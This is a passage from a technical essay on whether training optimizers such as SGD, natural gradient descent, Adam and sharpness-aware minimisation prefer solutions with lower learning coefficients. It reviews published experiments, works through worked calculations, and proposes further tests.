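- **Equal loss.** Ask for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, so that the loss has a minimum at finite weights, and turn off weight decay. Then train until the losses agree within the tolerance for that λ difference and dataset size.
- **λ before counts.** Estimate λ̂ for several networks of each kind, and predict the more common rule before counting runs. Repeat the estimates at several localization strengths to separate λ from curvature.
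- **Independent runs.** Use new starting weights for every run. About 200 runs are enough to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one with reasonable confidence.
- **Matched runs without batch noise.** Repeat the training from the same starting weights, using the whole dataset at every step. If the split stays the same, gradient noise doesn't explain it.
- **Several dataset sizes.** Check whether the odds of the lower-λ rule grow with the number of strings, as the scaling claim requires.

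A single pair of rules would not be enough, because even if λ had no effect, SGD would have a 50% chance of favouring the rule with the lower λ. The experiment needs several architectures or tasks, including some where the solution with the lower λ is harder to reach from typical starting weights.

One of Levine's open problems involves a much smaller task. A network learns to imitate an agent that collects a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of a line in the training data. "Move right" and "go to the coin" both fit this data perfectly and differ only when the coin is somewhere else. Levine asks how likely the network is to learn each policy from random starting weights, which is an open question even for a two-layer network of width two. With squared error instead of Levine's logistic loss, it might be possible to calculate λ exactly for both policies in a network this small, and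 thousands of training runs would take little compute.

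## Whether learning rate, batch size and optimizer change the coefficient at equal loss

Another test is to change only the learning rate, batch size or update rule, keeping the network and data fixed. These settings don't affect λ at a given solution. If the geometry of the loss alone determined where training ends, two optimizers that reach the same loss would therefore end at similar values of λ. Different values would mean that at least one optimizer has a bias that the geometry doesn't explain.

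In a small enough network, the choice of optimizer can change the coefficient at equal loss. One example is the earlier network u(v·x) with three inputs and a target of zero, where λ is 1/2 if training ends at u = 0 and 3/2 if it ends at v = 0. Gradient flow ends at u = 0 whenever |u| starts smaller than the length of v. Sign descent, which is the optimizer Adam without its running averages, moves every weight toward zero at the same speed, so it ends at u = 0 only if |u| starts smaller than the largest entry of v in absolute value. Starting from u = 1.5 and v = (1, 1, 1), gradient flow ends at λ = 1/2 and sign descent at λ = 3/2, both with a loss of exactly zero. From standard Gaussian starting weights, sign descent reaches the higher λ in 25% of runs and gradient flow in 18%.

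For larger networks, the evidence consists of estimates of the learning coefficient λ, and the losses are rarely exactly equal. Larger loss differences are tolerable than in small models, though, because the differences in λ can also be larger. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 100 in λ is equivalent to a loss difference of 0.022 nats per example.

### Entropy-SGD

Entropy-SGD, due to Chaudhari and colleagues, looks for wide regions of low loss on purpose. It tries to minimise not L(w) but

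F(w) = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w′) − (γ/2)‖w′ − w‖²) dw′

which is the local free energy of the region around w. Lau and colleagues compared it with SGD on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 1.9 million parameters. Both optimizers had a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 512. Over 80 runs each, λ̂ was on the order of 1,000 for both, and lower for entropy-SGD.

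After 200 passes through the training data, the networks misclassified fewer than six of the 60,000 training images. The paper doesn't report their cross-entropy loss. If λ̂ differed by 100 between two networks, a loss gap of 0.018 would cancel the difference in the free energy, but networks with so few errors probably differ in loss by less than that.

The result is only weak evidence about SGD's own preference, since entropy-SGD directly reduces almost the same quantity that the estimator measures. It does suggest that solutions with a lower λ̂ and a nearly perfect fit were available, and that SGD didn't find them. If λ differed by 100, the posterior would favour those solutions by about 1,100 nats, ignoring constants. That is some evidence against the view that SGD samples as a posterior does, though SGD could still prefer a low λ among the minima it can reach.

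### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

In later experiments, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images and varied one SGD setting at a time, with five random seeds for each value.

| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
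| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

λ̂ fell as the learning rate or momentum rose and as the batch size shrank, while test accuracy rose. Repeating the first two sweeps with momentum of 0.9 gave similar results. The training loss reached zero, as far as a plot can show, in most runs. Where two losses are both below 0.02 and λ̂ differs by 100 or more, the difference in λ outweighs the difference in loss.

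A small difference in loss can still affect the measurement of λ̂. When a network gives the right answer a probability of 1 − q, with q small, the loss on that example is about q, and so is its curvature with respect to the network's output. Training a network from a loss of 0.001 to 0.0001 therefore reduces the curvature roughly tenfold, whether or not the solution becomes more degenerate. In 30,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.2 takes training 40 times as far as 0.005, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by ten. The runs with the higher learning rate or with momentum probably finished at a lower loss, and so with less curvature.

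As in the grokking experiments, λ̂ partly measures curvature here, this time because the sampling chains were short. They had 3,000 steps in the learning-rate and momentum sweeps and 2,500 in the batch-size sweep. With a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, that is too few to spread out fully along weakly curved directions. On a quadratic loss, a direction of curvature h adds about

½ · (1 − exp(−2.6h))

to λ̂ in a chain of 3,000 steps. At h = 5 that is the full ½, but at h = 0.1 it is only 0.11.

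The batch-size sweep is the best evidence of the three. Every run used the same learning rate and number of steps, so longer training can't explain the lower λ̂ at small batches. Runs with a batch size of 16 made 32 passes through the data, compared with 2,048 for runs with a batch size of 1,024. But the lower λ̂ could still reflect lower curvature.

### Natural gradient descent

Natural gradient descent (NGD) measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions, not by how far it moves the weights. Its update is

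w ← w − η F⁻¹ ∇L

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the log-probability gradients when labels come from the network's own predictions. At a minimum where the network matches the true distribution, F equals the Hessian. In a direction of curvature h, an SGD step shrinks the distance to the minimum by a fraction ηh, while an NGD step shrinks it by η in every direction. With η = 0.01 and h = 0.0001, SGD needs about 690,000 steps to halve the distance and NGD needs 69.

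Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers, and a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Across a range of network sizes, the networks trained with NGD had a higher λ̂ and a higher Hessian trace than those trained with SGD, and the differences were far too large to be chance. They recorded the training loss but compared networks after the same number of epochs, so the losses may have differed too much for λ to be the deciding term.

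In a second experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until its loss and λ̂ levelled off, then continued training one copy with SGD and another with NGD. λ̂ often rose under NGD but stayed steady or rose more slowly under SGD. A larger NGD learning rate made λ̂ rise faster and plateau higher. As a control, they raised SGD's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, and λ̂ did not rise.

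In the control, SGD's loss fell sharply after the change, which shows that a further fall in loss doesn't by itself raise λ̂. It also shows that SGD was far from a minimum at the switch. Saghir and colleagues conclude that NGD steers away from degenerate minima, but the experiment may not have started at one.

The learning rates aren't comparable either. NGD uses F + κI instead of F because F has eigenvalues near zero. Saghir and colleagues set κ to a fraction α of the mean eigenvalue, so the step in the flattest directions is η/κ times the gradient. If the mean eigenvalue is 0.001 and α is 0.01, κ is 0.00001, and a nominal learning rate η of 0.01 acts like 1,000 in those directions. They argue that larger steps don't explain the result, since the size of the updates changed little after the switch in one comparison. But two updates of the same size can move very different distances along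 the flat directions.

### What rescaling does to the noise

In the network u(v·x) with whitened inputs, the natural gradient descent (NGD) step is always parallel to the gradient. Without noise, NGD therefore follows the same path as gradient descent at a different speed and ends at the same learning coefficient λ. With noise, the two can differ because rescaling by the Fisher matrix F changes the noise.

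Smith, Duckworth and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space*, proved that NGD on small batches approaches a tempered posterior near a minimum where F is positive definite, provided the learning rate is small and the network's predictions approach the true label probabilities. This makes Saghir and colleagues' finding look paradoxical, because the optimizer closer to a Bayesian sampler ended at the higher λ̂.

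The resolution may be that F varies with the parameters, and a positive definite F excludes degenerate minima. Smith and colleagues proposed a corrected version of NGD that accounts for this variation. Its steady-state density contains an extra factor |det F|^(1/2), the Jeffreys prior, which vanishes where F is singular. Uncorrected NGD is biased even more strongly against points where F is singular. With one parameter, small steps and gradient noise of variance F, its density is proportional to F · exp(−L/T).

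Suppose a model with one parameter has output w²x near one minimum and wx near another, with a target of zero at both. The first has a loss proportional to w⁴, so λ = 1/4, and F proportional to w². The second has λ = 1/2 and a constant F. The probability of each basin shrinks as a power of the temperature T, and a smaller power means a larger share at low T:

| Method | Extra factor in the density | Power at the degenerate minimum | Power at the regular minimum |
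|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics | None | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Corrected NGD | F^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Uncorrected NGD | F | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Langevin dynamics favours the degenerate minimum, corrected natural gradient descent (NGD) favours neither, and uncorrected NGD favours the regular one. SGD's noise fades as w approaches zero, so SGD collapses onto the degenerate minimum once it is close. NGD multiplies the same noise by the inverse Fisher information matrix, F⁻¹, which makes the noise grow as w approaches zero.

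This also fits Saghir and colleagues' finding that more smoothing lowered NGD's λ̂, since NGD behaves like SGD with a larger learning rate where F is much smaller than κ. But the calculation applies only if noise persists at the minimum, and networks that fit MNIST almost perfectly have little noise there.

### Adam, Muon and sharpness-aware training

Adam also rescales its steps, dividing each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared Adam with SGD on 5,000 MNIST images over many settings. Adam's mean final λ̂ was lower than SGD's, at 3.1 (standard deviation 5.8) against 12.5 (standard deviation 11.8), whereas NGD's was higher than SGD's. Adam's mean test accuracy was also lower, at 90.4% against 94.1%. The paper doesn't report training loss. If Adam's training loss were 0.016 nats higher than SGD's, that would cancel its lower λ̂ in the free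 energy, and the gap was probably larger than that if some Adam runs trained badly.

For SGD, they found little correlation between λ̂ and the learning rate, unlike Lau and colleagues. λ̂ varied with batch size, but they attribute this to the estimator's sensitivity to batch size. If they are right, the results of the CIFAR-10 batch-size sweep are also less reliable, although Lau and colleagues used a sampling batch size of 2,048 for every network in it.

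Other recent comparisons match the loss much better but don't measure λ̂. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) trains small networks with several optimizers to separate even from odd digits, until the loss reaches 10⁻⁸. With 2,048 images, a difference of 1 in λ changes the free energy as much as a loss difference of 0.0037 nats per example, so the loss gap between these networks is negligible. The optimizers differed in which measure of weight size determined the solution they approached. Estimating λ for these networks would be a better test than any of the comparisons above.

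An optimizer can prefer some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to λ. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) cites results for linear classifiers in which gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, while Adam approaches the one whose largest weight is smallest. A linear classifier has no degenerate weight settings if its inputs vary in every direction.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect of Adam's per-weight scaling by comparing Adam with scalar-Adam, a variant without it, in experiments that fit matrices. With training loss at or below 10⁻⁵, scalar-Adam approached gradient descent's solution as the learning rate fell, while ordinary Adam's solution remained different. In one case, Adam's effective rank rose from 22 to 28 as its loss fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003. This is good evidence that Adam has a preference that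 persists at small learning rates. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that Muon, which evens out the singular values of each matrix update, has a higher effective rank than gradient descent or Adam at the same loss. However, a difference in effective rank doesn't imply a difference in λ, since fits of rank one and rank two had the same λ in the earlier matrix-completion example.

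Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes each gradient after a small step uphill. According to *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025), it behaves like SGD on a loss surface where each curvature h is replaced by h + ch², where c depends on the size of the uphill step. For c = 1, a curvature of 10 becomes 110, while 0.01 becomes 0.0101. SAM therefore leaves sharp minima sooner than SGD does, but it hardly affects the flat directions that lower the learning coefficient λ.

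### Can temperature explain the differences?

A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that these settings change only the temperature. For natural gradient descent, Smith and colleagues derive a temperature of about η/(2B) in units of the average loss, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. If SGD is treated the same way, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch raises the temperature. Momentum μ also raises it, by increasing the effective learning rate to η/(1 − μ). The reply therefore covers all the settings that Lau and colleagues varied.

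At equal loss, however, it predicts the wrong direction. A basin's share is proportional to T^λ, so raising T weakens the preference for low λ. In the learning-rate sweep, T would rise from about 0.000005 to 0.0002, which would reduce the advantage of a solution whose λ is lower by 100 from 1,220 nats to 850.

Raising the temperature favours the solution with the lower λ only if that solution has a higher loss. Suppose its loss is higher by 0.05. At the lower temperature the penalty for this is about 10,000 nats, so the other solution is preferred. At the higher temperature the penalty is only 260 nats, and the solution with the lower λ is preferred. The reply can therefore explain the sweeps if the hotter runs fit the training data worse. It can't explain the sweeps in which every training loss was close to zero. In those, the solution with the lower λ should be preferred by hundreds of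 nats at every learning rate, so λ̂ should hardly vary.

Slow drift, which requires no steady state, explains these runs better. Noise moves the parameters faster at a higher learning rate or a smaller batch size, so after a fixed number of steps, a run with either setting has moved farther toward lower λ.

Some effects of the learning rate exist without any noise. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) finds that the largest curvature settles near 2/η with very large batches and lower with smaller ones. At full batch the temperature would be zero, but raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 still lowers this limit from 200 to 20. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) shows that splitting one large step into several small-batch steps adds a correction, proportional to the square of the smaller learning rate, that changes the path itself as well as the noise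 around it.

The reply doesn't apply to entropy-SGD, which used the same learning rate, batch size and momentum as SGD but a different objective. It also doesn't apply to NGD, whose noise has a different shape, unless a single change of learning rate could make NGD's results match SGD's.

### Does the optimizer bias the estimate?

Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that λ̂ suits SGD better than it suits Adam, because Adam effectively measures distance differently. This explanation can apply to λ̂ but not to λ itself, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

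If two weights u and v must have a product of 0.05, λ is 1/2 at every minimum, but the curvature is u² + v², which is 0.1 when the weights are equal and 5 when u is 100 times v. With the 3,000-step chains of the CIFAR-10 sweeps, λ̂ would be about 0.11 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An optimizer that leaves the layers less balanced can therefore appear to find less degenerate solutions. Lau and colleagues obtained stable estimates for rescaled ReLU networks, but only after adjusting the sampler's step size by hand for each layer.

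λ̂ is also too low when a run stops above the minimum loss of its basin, because the estimator subtracts the loss at the endpoint. With 50,000 examples and the usual β, every 0.01 nats of excess loss lowers λ̂ by 46. A noisy optimizer can therefore seem to reach a lower λ because it hasn't converged to the minimum.

A different estimator would help detect such errors. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a way to estimate the volume around a trained network from a few samples, without a long SGLD run. Comparing volumes at two tolerances would give an estimate of λ that doesn't depend on an SGLD chain.

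### Separating temperature from preference

The decisive experiment would train a small network on squared error with fresh label noise and no weight decay, using SGD, NGD, Adam and Langevin dynamics, each at several learning rates. Half the runs would start from a solution with low λ and half from one with high λ. If λ still differs between the two halves at the end, training hasn't reached a steady state, and temperature can't be the explanation.

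Before measuring λ, one would finish every run with the same noiseless gradient descent, taking small steps until all the losses agree within the tolerance. This removes the height error. In a small enough network, one could then calculate λ without the sampler, as in the test proposed for modular addition with p = 11.

The experimenter would plot λ against each run's average excess loss before the final descent. If only temperature affects λ, the points for every optimizer should lie on one curve. If NGD has a higher λ than SGD at every level of excess loss, it tends to find higher-λ solutions for a reason that changing the learning rate cannot reproduce.

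A last set of SGD runs would keep η/B fixed, with learning rates of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16 and batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256. Runs with larger learning rates would take fewer steps, so that total training time (learning rate times number of steps) stays equal. The temperature and the speed of the noise-driven drift would then be about the same in all three settings, and any remaining difference in λ would have to come from the size of the steps.
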